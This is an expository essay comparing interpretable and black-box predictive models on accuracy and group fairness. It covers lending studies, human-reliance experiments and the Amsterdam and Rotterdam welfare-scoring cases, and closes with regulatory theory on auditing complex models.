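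So in 2026 a lender or hospital with good tabular data has a fair chance of finding an explainable boosting machine nearly as accurate as its best black box. It has much less reason to expect this of a tree with four or five questions. The heart attack study didn't test such a tree, and in the kidney study even a CART tree with dozens of leaves was 2.7 points behind.

### Images and text

Small rules can't compete with complex models on photographs and documents. Rudin attributes this to the very low noise in these tasks. Whether a picture contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so a more complicated model can keep improving, whereas a model of loan defaults would soon be fitting noise. A tree that splits on the brightness of single pixels has no realistic way to recognise the chair.

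Models that use images or text have to be transparent in a different way from small decision trees. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities, and users can look at each pair of images. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which the researchers built them. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so users can see that it matched two heads but can't follow why it rated them as similar. An employer can still have staff extract a few facts from each CV for a small tree, but the tree can't use anything they leave out.

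### What one point of accuracy means for applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans, and the lender approves the same number of them whichever model it uses. If the lender replaces a boosted model with a tree that is one percentage point less accurate, it makes 1,000 more mistakes. Since the number of approvals is fixed, every extra defaulter who gets a loan takes the place of someone who would have repaid. The tree therefore wrongly refuses 500 more people and wrongly approves 500 more. If the gap were 2.7 points, as with CART in the kidney study, the tree would wrongly refuse 1,350 more people than the boosted model.

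With the penalty λ set to 0.01, Rudin's programs could drop a question that would have prevented almost one mistake per hundred people in the training data. If the loss is the same among new applicants, this lender could be turning away almost 500 creditworthy people to make its rule one question shorter. A smaller λ would keep the question, but the tree would be harder to read.

Rudin replies that such gaps are small compared with what people gain by reading a model and then repairing the data. In the New York power grid project, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data, less than the gain from the engineers' corrections. The heart attack study fits her view, because the choice of variables mattered far more than the choice of model. However, a lender that has repaired its data can also fit a boosted model to them. If that model is still a point more accurate, the lender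 must choose between using a rule that applicants can read and lending to 500 more people who would repay their loans.

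## Which kind of model gives smaller gaps between groups

The 500 creditworthy people whom a less accurate tree turns away may come disproportionately from one group. Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy, so they have to fit both kinds of model to the same records and compare the results for each group. In the few studies that did this, simpler models usually had somewhat smaller gaps between groups when nobody tried to reduce the gaps. Trying to reduce the gaps tended to change them more than the choice of model did.

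### Mortgages: who gains from a more flexible model

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictably Unequal?* that a powerful model could widen the gap between racial groups in two ways, even without data on race. It could make better use of legitimate variables such as income, because it can fit curved relationships and combinations of variables that a simple formula misses. Or it could infer race from the permitted variables, much as a program could identify divorced borrowers from surnames and closed joint accounts.

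The first possibility is less intuitive. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have light, moderate and heavy debts, and 2, 4 and 12 per cent of them default, respectively. The best-fitting straight line predicts 1, 6 and 11 per cent. A flexible model fits all three rates exactly, so it lowers the estimate for people with moderate debts and raises it for everyone else. If white borrowers are more likely than black borrowers to have moderate debts, a larger share of them will get a lower estimate, even though the model has no information about race beyond the debts.

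Fuster and colleagues used records of about 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare logistic regression with black-box models, including a random forest. About 65 per cent of white and Asian borrowers got a lower risk estimate from the random forest than from the regression, compared with about 50 per cent of black and Hispanic borrowers. They attribute most of this difference to the forest's flexibility and little to its inferring race from other variables, so removing proxies for race would not have narrowed the gap much.

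A lender that switched back from the forest to the regression would lower its risk estimates for about half of black and Hispanic borrowers and 35 per cent of white and Asian borrowers. This would help black and Hispanic borrowers relative to white and Asian borrowers, but it would make the estimates less accurate and raise them for the other half of black and Hispanic borrowers.

The result also depends on what one measures. Fuster and colleagues expect the black boxes to give lower interest rates to groups that already pay less, but also to let more people from disadvantaged groups get a mortgage. A lender could therefore widen the gap in rates while lending to more of the people it used to refuse. Their evidence on this is limited because their data cover only mortgages that lenders made. Their transparent model was a regression, so their results are weak evidence about small trees.

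### Twenty thousand loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared approval decisions directly, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The models could use 38 variables to predict who would default within a year, including credit scores, debts, use of the lender's app and answers to psychological tests. About 15 per cent of applicants defaulted. The lender had no data on ethnicity, so Alcarva identified a disadvantaged group by surname and type of postcode. In the table, the AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than people who repay, and the selection-rate ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's.

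| Model | AUC | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression with reweighting | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Gradient-boosted trees with an adversary | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The regression's ratio falls well short of the 0.8 set by the four-fifths rule, and the neural network's is even lower. But the methods for reducing the gap make more difference than the choice between those two models. Reweighting raises the regression's ratio by 0.18 and lowers its AUC by 1.1 points, so the regression ranks about one more pair in a hundred wrongly.

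Reweighting gives some past borrowers more influence than others when the lender fits the model, so that default is equally common in each group. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B would default, an average of 30. Each defaulter in group A therefore gets a weight of 30/40, or 0.75, and each defaulter in group B gets 30/20, or 1.5. People who repay get weights of about 1.17 in group A and 0.875 in group B. After reweighting, a variable that predicted default only because it identifies members of group A no longer helps the model.

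But reweighting has little effect on a variable that predicts default within each group, as missed payments do in the example. With the new weights, the estimated risk for people who missed a payment falls from 60 to 56 per cent, and the risk for the others rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. A lender that refuses anyone above 30 per cent would still refuse the same people, so the selection-rate ratio would stay at 0.5. A regression on 38 variables has many small coefficients that can shift and change the order of applicants, whereas a tree with one good split has almost nothing to adjust.

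Alcarva used a different method for the boosted trees in the table. As the trees trained, a second model (the adversary) predicted each applicant's group from the first model's internal results, and training penalized the first model whenever the prediction was correct. The resulting black box had a much better ratio and a higher AUC than the ordinary regression. A third method, which changes decisions close to the cut-off, raised the neural network's ratio to 0.81. After treatment, the three kinds of model had almost the same ratio.

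However, some of Alcarva's figures are inconsistent. The regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than other applicants. If the ratio of the two approval rates was 0.67, the rates were only about 12 and 17 per cent. Since 85 per cent of applicants repaid, a model that approved so few could classify at most about a third of applicants correctly, but Alcarva reports an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. The regression also has a weight for membership of the disadvantaged group that raises the estimated odds of default by 43 per cent, although Alcarva says that no group variable was an input. If group membership was an input, proxies were not the only cause of the gap. The order of the models may still be right, and it agrees with the mortgage study, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

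### Trees with one or two levels

The clearest result in favour of tiny trees comes from *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which uses US income data from one district in California. The researchers split each prediction into the contributions of the individual variables, then train a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions. The more accurate the second model is, the less equally the first model treats the groups. Trees with one or two levels of questions did best on this measure. Unequal treatment increased as the models became more complex, then levelled off.

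This is probably because a tiny tree distinguishes so little between people. A tree with one question produces only two patterns of contributions, which give the second model very little information. A rule that gave everybody the same answer would get a perfect result. The lender's four-question tree at the start is three levels deep, so it is bigger than the trees that did best.

### Building a tree with a limit on the gap

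An analyst can also put fairness into the search for a tree. The method of Jo and colleagues describes a tree as a long list of yes-or-no choices, which cover the question at each branching point, where the tree stops and what each leaf predicts. A general-purpose optimisation program then looks for the combination of choices that classifies the most past cases correctly. For every pair of groups p and p′, the tree must also satisfy

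|share of p with a favourable prediction − share of p′ with a favourable prediction| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest gap the analyst will accept. To limit gaps in false positive rates instead, the program counts only the people without the bad outcome. The program needs to know each person's group when it builds the tree, but the finished tree doesn't have to ask about it.

The tree that refuses anyone with a missed payment approves 40 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. If δ is 0.05, the program must reject that tree, however accurate it is. If missed payments were the only variable, the only permissible trees would approve everyone or refuse everyone. With more variables, the program may find a tree that predicts default almost as well and has a smaller gap.

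Jo and colleagues tested trees of one to three levels on three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness:

- COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants in Florida, where the task is to predict reoffending and the groups are racial.
- Adult, with 30,162 people from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 and the groups are men and women.
- German, with 1,000 borrowers, where the task is to separate good credit from bad and the groups are people aged 25 or under and everyone older.

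They compared the trees with logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other models, each combined with a method for reducing gaps. When the gaps were the same size, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases than the tree. Among 100,000 loan applicants, the tree would make 4,200 more mistakes. In the German data, a random forest beat the two-level trees by an average of 6 points.

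These averages cover only gaps that both kinds of model achieved. The trees often achieved gaps close to zero, while no other method consistently got below 5 points. On the COMPAS data, a neural network was about 3 points more accurate than a two-level tree where the two could be compared, but none of the network's results had a gap under 15 points.

In the COMPAS data, the program may have reached near-complete parity at the strictest limits by finding trees that predict hardly anything. Its trees were right 55 to 68 per cent of the time, with gaps of 0 to 25 points. A little under half of these defendants reoffended, so a rule predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 55 per cent of the time and would treat every group identically. A court that wanted useful predictions would have to accept a larger gap.

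The result also doesn't show that trees are better suited to parity than black boxes. Jo and colleagues think their method did well because it sets a hard limit on the gap. The methods they used with the complex models mostly reduce the gap by adding a penalty or changing the data, and don't guarantee how large the remaining gap will be.

Comparisons with two earlier methods for building fair trees support this. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy choose each question by what it reveals about both the outcome and a person's group, then change the predictions in some leaves until the gap is small enough. At the same gap, Jo and colleagues' trees were 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than trees from different versions of that method. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos search for the best whole tree but add a penalty for unfairness to the objective. Their trees were about as accurate as Jo and colleagues',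 but their program was slower and could limit only gaps in favourable predictions.

The older method of Kamiran and colleagues takes less than five seconds. Jo and colleagues' program took an average of 50 minutes to build a two-level tree on the COMPAS data, and with three levels it almost always reached its three-hour limit without proving that it had found the best tree. For the Adult data, they had to train it on a sample of 2,700 people. An agency that builds one tree every few years can wait that long, but Jo and colleagues' method isn't practical yet for larger trees or millions of records.

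*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) uses trees to decide which programme each person should join. When the tree could use two sensitive attributes, the association between those attributes and people's programmes was 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the attributes reduced the association but left a notable amount. Assigning everyone to the same programme eliminated the association but produced worse results for participants overall.

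The researchers then adjusted the remaining variables to weaken their links with the sensitive attributes, which made the trees harder to read. For example, a woman can't easily check whether her income is above a tree's cut-off once the part predicted by her sex has been subtracted. The researchers used partly random splits to make the adjusted trees readable again, and describe the result as a middle ground between benefit, fairness and readability. Ferry and colleagues treat the conflict between reducing gaps and keeping models readable as a general one, since many methods for reducing gaps transform the variables or correct the predictions afterwards in ways that a person can't follow. Reweighting and hard limits on the gap avoid the conflict, because the finished model still uses the original variables.

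### Choosing the fairest of many good models

Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on this disagreement. If the best model is wrong about 10 per cent of people, an equally accurate model can disagree with it on up to 20 per cent of them, because the two may make entirely different mistakes. With a 25 per cent error rate, they can disagree on up to half. When the disagreements fall unevenly across groups, the models also differ in fairness.

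Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how far a deliberate search could reduce the gap between groups. They treat a model as a list of decisions, one for each person, and start from the most accurate list. Changing one decision among N people lowers the expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, where p is that person's chance of the outcome. Refusing someone with a 52 per cent chance of repaying therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.04, while refusing someone with a 90 per cent chance lowers it by 0.8. The search starts with the changes that lower accuracy least and stops when the gap has gone or the allowed loss of accuracy has been used up.

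This can close a moderate gap with very little loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and its approval rate is 6 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second, a difference of 30 people. It can close the gap by refusing 15 borderline applicants it would have approved in the first group and approving 15 it would have refused in the second. If each change reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.1 on average, the lender makes 3 fewer correct decisions in 1,000, which lowers its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

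In the German data and in health records on 184,308 people, Dai and colleagues could remove the whole gap in favourable predictions while losing less than half a point of accuracy. In the Adult data, doing so lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models they picked at random from those with the same accuracy had much larger gaps than the fairest one. A lender that looks only at accuracy is therefore very unlikely to choose the fairest of its equally accurate models.

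But the search uses group membership to choose which decisions to change, an advantage many lenders don't have. It always changes the most borderline cases, so the result is the same as giving each group its own cut-off. A lender could set separate cut-offs for a scorecard as easily as for a black box, and the scorecard would still be readable. The law is again an obstacle in US lending, although Dai and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about how far a company may use protected attributes to reduce a gap.

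A more cautious approach is to build many models without regard to group, then compare their gaps and keep the fairest. In the German data, among randomly chosen models within two points of the best accuracy, the fairest 2.5 per cent had gaps at least 46 per cent smaller than the most accurate model's. Dai and colleagues call the results of this approach mixed, and how well it works depends on the dataset.

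Their set of models also has no restriction on form, so it includes lists of decisions that no ordinary program would produce and that can treat people differently without any consistent rule. Langlade and colleagues studied how much fairness varies among readable models, which is more relevant to advocates of transparency. They examined scorecards and decision diagrams, the latter resembling trees whose branches can rejoin. For each type, an optimisation program found the smallest and largest gaps between groups among models of a given length and accuracy. Even among models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy, some strongly favoured a protected group and others clearly disadvantaged it.

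One of their scorecards, from a larger set with a looser accuracy requirement, shows how unfair a readable rule can be. It predicts whether a credit-card customer will miss the next payment. The card gives five points for each of two recent late payments and two points for being a woman, along with a few other items, and predicts default above ten points. A man who was late both times and scores on nothing else gets ten points, so the card predicts that he will pay, while a woman with the same record gets twelve and is predicted to default.

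Langlade and colleagues also found that strict limits on length narrow the range of fairness available and may harm some subgroups more than others. A lender that insists on a four-question tree may therefore find no fair alternative, even if one exists among eight-question trees. Because the researchers measured accuracy on the training data, a model that looks fair and accurate in their search could be less so for new applicants.

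### Whether the search matters more than the type of model

If equally accurate models can differ this much, a lender might improve fairness more by searching for a better model of any type than by replacing a black box with a tree. Alcarva's figures, if roughly right, support this. Moving from the neural network to the regression raised the ratio by 0.09, while reweighting the regression raised it by twice as much. Jo and colleagues' trees had gaps from 0 to 25 points on the same COMPAS data, depending on the limit they set.

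The mortgage study is consistent with this, because Fuster and colleagues compared models that nobody had adjusted for fairness. But it shows that a lender who doesn't adjust for fairness can widen the gap just by switching to a more flexible model.

The advantage of small trees in a search is that there are few enough of them for a program to prove, in some cases, that no other tree of the same size is both as accurate and fairer. A lender whose tree still has a large gap could show that proof to a court or regulator. Boosted models have too many possible forms to search completely, so the lender couldn't offer the same proof for them, though it could still reduce the gap by finding a fairer model. But a tree's gap may be large only because the lender insisted on a small tree, and the proof wouldn't show that.

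Most of the evidence for searching comes from a few old datasets. Jo and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both used the German and Adult data, and Raff and colleagues' fair forests also used census data on income. The income data are used to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, which no lender or court has to decide. The German data have only 1,000 borrowers, so Jo and colleagues tested each model on 250 people, and one mistake changes the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. The accuracy lost by closing the gap also differed at least fourfold between the German and Adult data, and a lender can't know in advance which dataset its own records will resemble.

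These studies also focus mostly on equalising favourable predictions, which is only one of the measures that matter. In the example with groups A and B, equalising approval at 80 per cent would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, because 24 of the 40 extra people approved in group A would default and 16 would repay.

In a July discussion paper, France's banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes disparity from bias and discrimination, and says that calling a disparity discrimination requires a judgement about values and context. It also notes that customer-protection rules in finance often protect people by not lending or selling to them, while the European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the risk of excluding them. Under the customer-protection standard, the lender would be failing the 24 people who can't afford the loan, whereas under the AI Act's standard it was failing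 the 16 who can when it used its original tree.

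## Whether people notice and correct unfairness in a model they can read

In experiments that imitate the work of loan officers and caseworkers, seeing a model's formula didn't make people better at catching its large errors, and explanations sometimes made their decisions less fair. Advocates of transparent models expect readers to notice when a model falls short of whichever standard of fairness a lender or hospital adopts, as the doctors noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia. Those doctors were experts examining the model itself, whereas a loan officer or caseworker usually looks at the result for one applicant, makes a decision and moves on to the next.

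### The flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the flat. Others saw the same estimates without the formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

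The last flat in the first experiment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms raised the model's estimate by $700,000, making it much too high. People who could read the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. Those with the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no more inclined to follow them on ordinary flats, where participants would have done better to accept the estimates unchanged.

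The second experiment cut the prices to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country, and got the same results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the screens carried a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did about as well as the others when they got the warning, but again did worse when they didn't.

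Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula showed people so many numbers that they overlooked what was odd about the flat. If so, a bank could help its loan officers by flagging unusual applications, or by having them make their own judgement before they see the model's prediction.

The results may not carry over to a judge reading a decision tree, because the participants were members of the public, the model was a weighted sum and the errors concerned prices. A small tree has fewer numbers than an eight-fact formula, but even the two-fact formula hindered people. The researchers, though, could design this test only because they had read the formula themselves. They saw how much it added for a bathroom and worked out which flats it would overprice. A readable formula therefore helped people looking for faults in the model, but not people using it to price one flat after another.

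### A two-question rule that nobody worked out

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) tested whether people would notice blatant discrimination. Its model predicts that black men will fail the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers, and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, which is less accurate than predicting a pass for everyone, since 94.8 per cent of the candidates passed.

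Each of 83 people judged eight candidates with the model's prediction in front of them. They saw different amounts of supporting material:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
- 27 people also saw statistics on its accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

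All the material was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the people who saw least. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw least mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

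The experiment was small, and the groups' ratings of the model's gender bias and overall ethics didn't differ significantly. Nobody saw the model's rule, so the experiment also doesn't show that people overlook discrimination in a rule they can read. Many more people would presumably have objected if they had seen the rule written as a decision tree that checks whether the candidate is black and whether the candidate is a man. The secret rule was a black box by Rudin's definition. A lender could mislead applicants in the same way by publishing its decision tree's accuracy and some attractive charts while keeping the tree secret.

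### When explanations did reveal unfairness

People can recognise unfairness when an explanation shows it directly. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) asked 160 people to rate the fairness of predictions from a logistic regression fitted to the Florida COMPAS data, with race as one of its inputs. Half of them saw a version corrected by altering the training data, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. People rated the corrected version fairer. In both versions, they gave lower ratings to predictions that would have been different for a defendant of another race.

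The most effective explanation seemed to be a plain statement that the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. However, it lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. The third of participants who thought using race was fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one.

Rating a model as unfair is also easier than making fairer decisions with it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a deliberately biased logistic regression. The model predicted that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay on time. Some participants worked with a version that used gender directly, while others had one that used the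 borrower's university and counted women's colleges against the borrower. Some people in each group also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

Where the model used gender, people who saw the chart were more likely to call the model unfair, but they accepted fewer women than did people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's decisions. One participant, who had been told about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

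Where the model used universities, the chart again led people to accept fewer women, but this time it didn't make them more likely to notice the unfairness. Some took the model's low rating of a women's college as evidence that the college was bad. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

Halfway through the experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them which universities had mostly female students. People who had the charts and both pieces of information became more likely to call the university model unfair, and they accepted more women than before. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had neither the charts nor the information, so the information mostly undid the harm the charts had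 done.

People may also judge a model by how acceptable its inputs look. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models made identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, but one relied on gendered words and the other on words about the job. Highlighting the gendered words made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model than highlighting the job-related ones, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. The extra overrides were no more accurate, but they narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women because people tended to override the stereotyped recommendations, whether right or wrong. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.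 A decision tree that uses only income and missed payments could similarly reassure its readers, even if its mistakes fall mostly on one group.

An alternative is to show people the measured bias instead of the inputs. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions in three ways: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were invented to keep them balanced. For each participant, the study measured the gap between the shares of black and white candidates denied parole, whichever group did worse. The average gap was smaller with the recommendation than without it, and smaller still with the chart. The gap between men and women followed the same pattern.

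But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small numbers of decisions produce large gaps by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would have no bias at all and would still show gaps almost identical to the ones in the study:

| | Decisions per person | Average ethnic gap in the study | Expected gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
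| With a recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With a recommendation and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand. The coin-tossing figures seem to contradict this, so the study is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

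Unlike the participants in these experiments, who had minutes to understand a model they couldn't change, the city of Amsterdam had years, a team of data scientists and full control over its model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias.

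Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the city also left out likely proxies such as postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city would refer any applicant with a score above 0.56 to the investigators.

In 2022 the city tested the model on earlier applications, and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by an investigative newsroom that later analysed the model, gives these results for the first version:

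| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that the city's staff judged about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants to need investigating. By Chouldechova's equation, rates that far apart make some conflict of this kind unavoidable. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

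The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, much as Alcarva did for the loan regression. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

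The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had already called on the city to abandon the project. It argued that the project was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

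The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, in which the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating.

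The excess of investigations probably arose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would arise about 15 per cent of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city couldn't be sure the model wasn't discriminating.

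In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased too. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

### What exposed the bias in Amsterdam

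Readability helped with some parts of the project. A caseworker could see which facts had raised an applicant's score and check whether they were correct. The Participation Council could discuss a short list of named variables, and its objections led the city to shorten the list further and to drop age. But the council needed only the list for this discussion, and a city could also publish such a list for a black box.

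Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center describes anyone discovering the bias by reading the model's curves, or correcting it by redrawing one. This is unsurprising because Smart Check, unlike the kidney equation, had no variable for the group it put at a disadvantage. Suppose the score rose with the number of addresses an applicant had registered, and recent migrants had moved more often. The curve would look reasonable to most readers. Someone would have to count the wrongly flagged people in each group to find out that the curve led the city to investigate more migrants needlessly.

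Testing by group revealed both the first bias and the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam could run these tests because it had data on applicants' nationality and sex, while DUO had no figures on its students' migration background. Amsterdam's tests could still miss bias against other groups, because the city checked only the groups it had thought of.

Open records partly made up for this. Lighthouse Reports requested the documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law barred the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. These showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that reweighting by nationality had widened this gap. The city said it had never looked at whether applicants had children. The journalists had to take the totals partly on trust, because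 they couldn't check them against the records and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The reweighted model had looked fair on old applications, and only the new applications in the pilot showed that it might not stay fair. A bank that checks its decision tree only once, before putting it into use, could also miss unfairness that appears later.

Readability didn't prevent unfairness in the rule that many Dutch cities used before Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the *fraudescorekaart*, a crude spreadsheet that more than a hundred municipalities, including Amsterdam, used for two decades to rate benefit recipients. The scorecard openly counted gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors, so any official who read it could have seen the problem that only a pilot revealed in Smart Check. Outsiders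 couldn't see it until journalists obtained the spreadsheet and reconstructed its calculations.

Rotterdam's welfare model was far harder to read than either. *rotterdam risk scores* explains that from 2017 it scored about 30,000 benefit recipients by passing 315 variables through 500 boosted trees. The variables included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested the model for bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that some of the data risked biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Journalists then spent a year negotiating for the model file, and got the training data only because officials sent it by accident, as Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn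 Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. With both, they could show that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender by running it on different people, without reading 500 trees. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have identified the model's biases before the city used it, just by examining the categories of data in it.

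## Whether to require simple models or to audit complex ones

If a regulator can test a lender's model as the journalists tested Rotterdam's, it has less reason to insist on a small decision tree, which may reject people who would have repaid. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes when a regulator should allow only simple models and when it should allow complex ones and control them through a summary of each model.

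### Two ways to control a lender's model

In their theory, the lender wants only to predict repayment accurately. The regulator wants that too, but it also wants a smaller difference between two groups' average scores. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read, so the regulator can see only a summary, the weighted sum of a few variables that comes closest to the lender's scores.

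The regulator can require the lender to use a short weighted sum and nothing else. It can then set every weight, but the model loses whatever the other variables would have added. Or it can allow any model and set only the weights in the summary. The lender then adjusts the part of its model that the summary captures and leaves the rest alone:

permitted score = lender's preferred score − its summary + the regulator's summary

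Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment and, independently, half have moved house in the past year. In the lender's model, a missed payment adds 30 percentage points to the risk of default and a recent move adds 10. A minority group moves more often, so the regulator would give up some accuracy to have a move add only 4. The regulator can set the average score and one weight.

- If it allows only a model based on missed payments, moves count for nothing. Every score is then 2 points away from what the regulator wants, too low for people who moved and too high for everyone else.
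- If it allows the complex model and sets the weight on missed payments, the lender still adds 10 points for a move. Every score is 3 points away.
- If it allows the complex model and sets the weight on moves, every score is what it wants.

A simple model therefore beats an audit of the wrong variable, and an audit of the right variable beats both. Blattner and colleagues prove the general condition. If L is the lender's preferred score and R the regulator's, the audit is better exactly when

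min E[(L − R − summary)²] < min E[(R − simple model)²]

Each side is the average squared error after choosing the best weights. In the example, the right side is 2² = 4, and the left side is 3² = 9 for missed payments and 0 for moves. So simple models are better only if the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to summarise than the regulator's entire preferred model. This usually requires a very large disagreement, or a simple model that loses very little accuracy.

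If the two sides disagree only about which people matter most, the regulator doesn't need to restrict a complex model at all. A hospital and a software vendor may have different patients in mind, but a prediction that is right for every patient suits them both. A simple formula has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the best compromise differs from one hospital to another. (This assumes enough data to learn the right prediction for everyone.)

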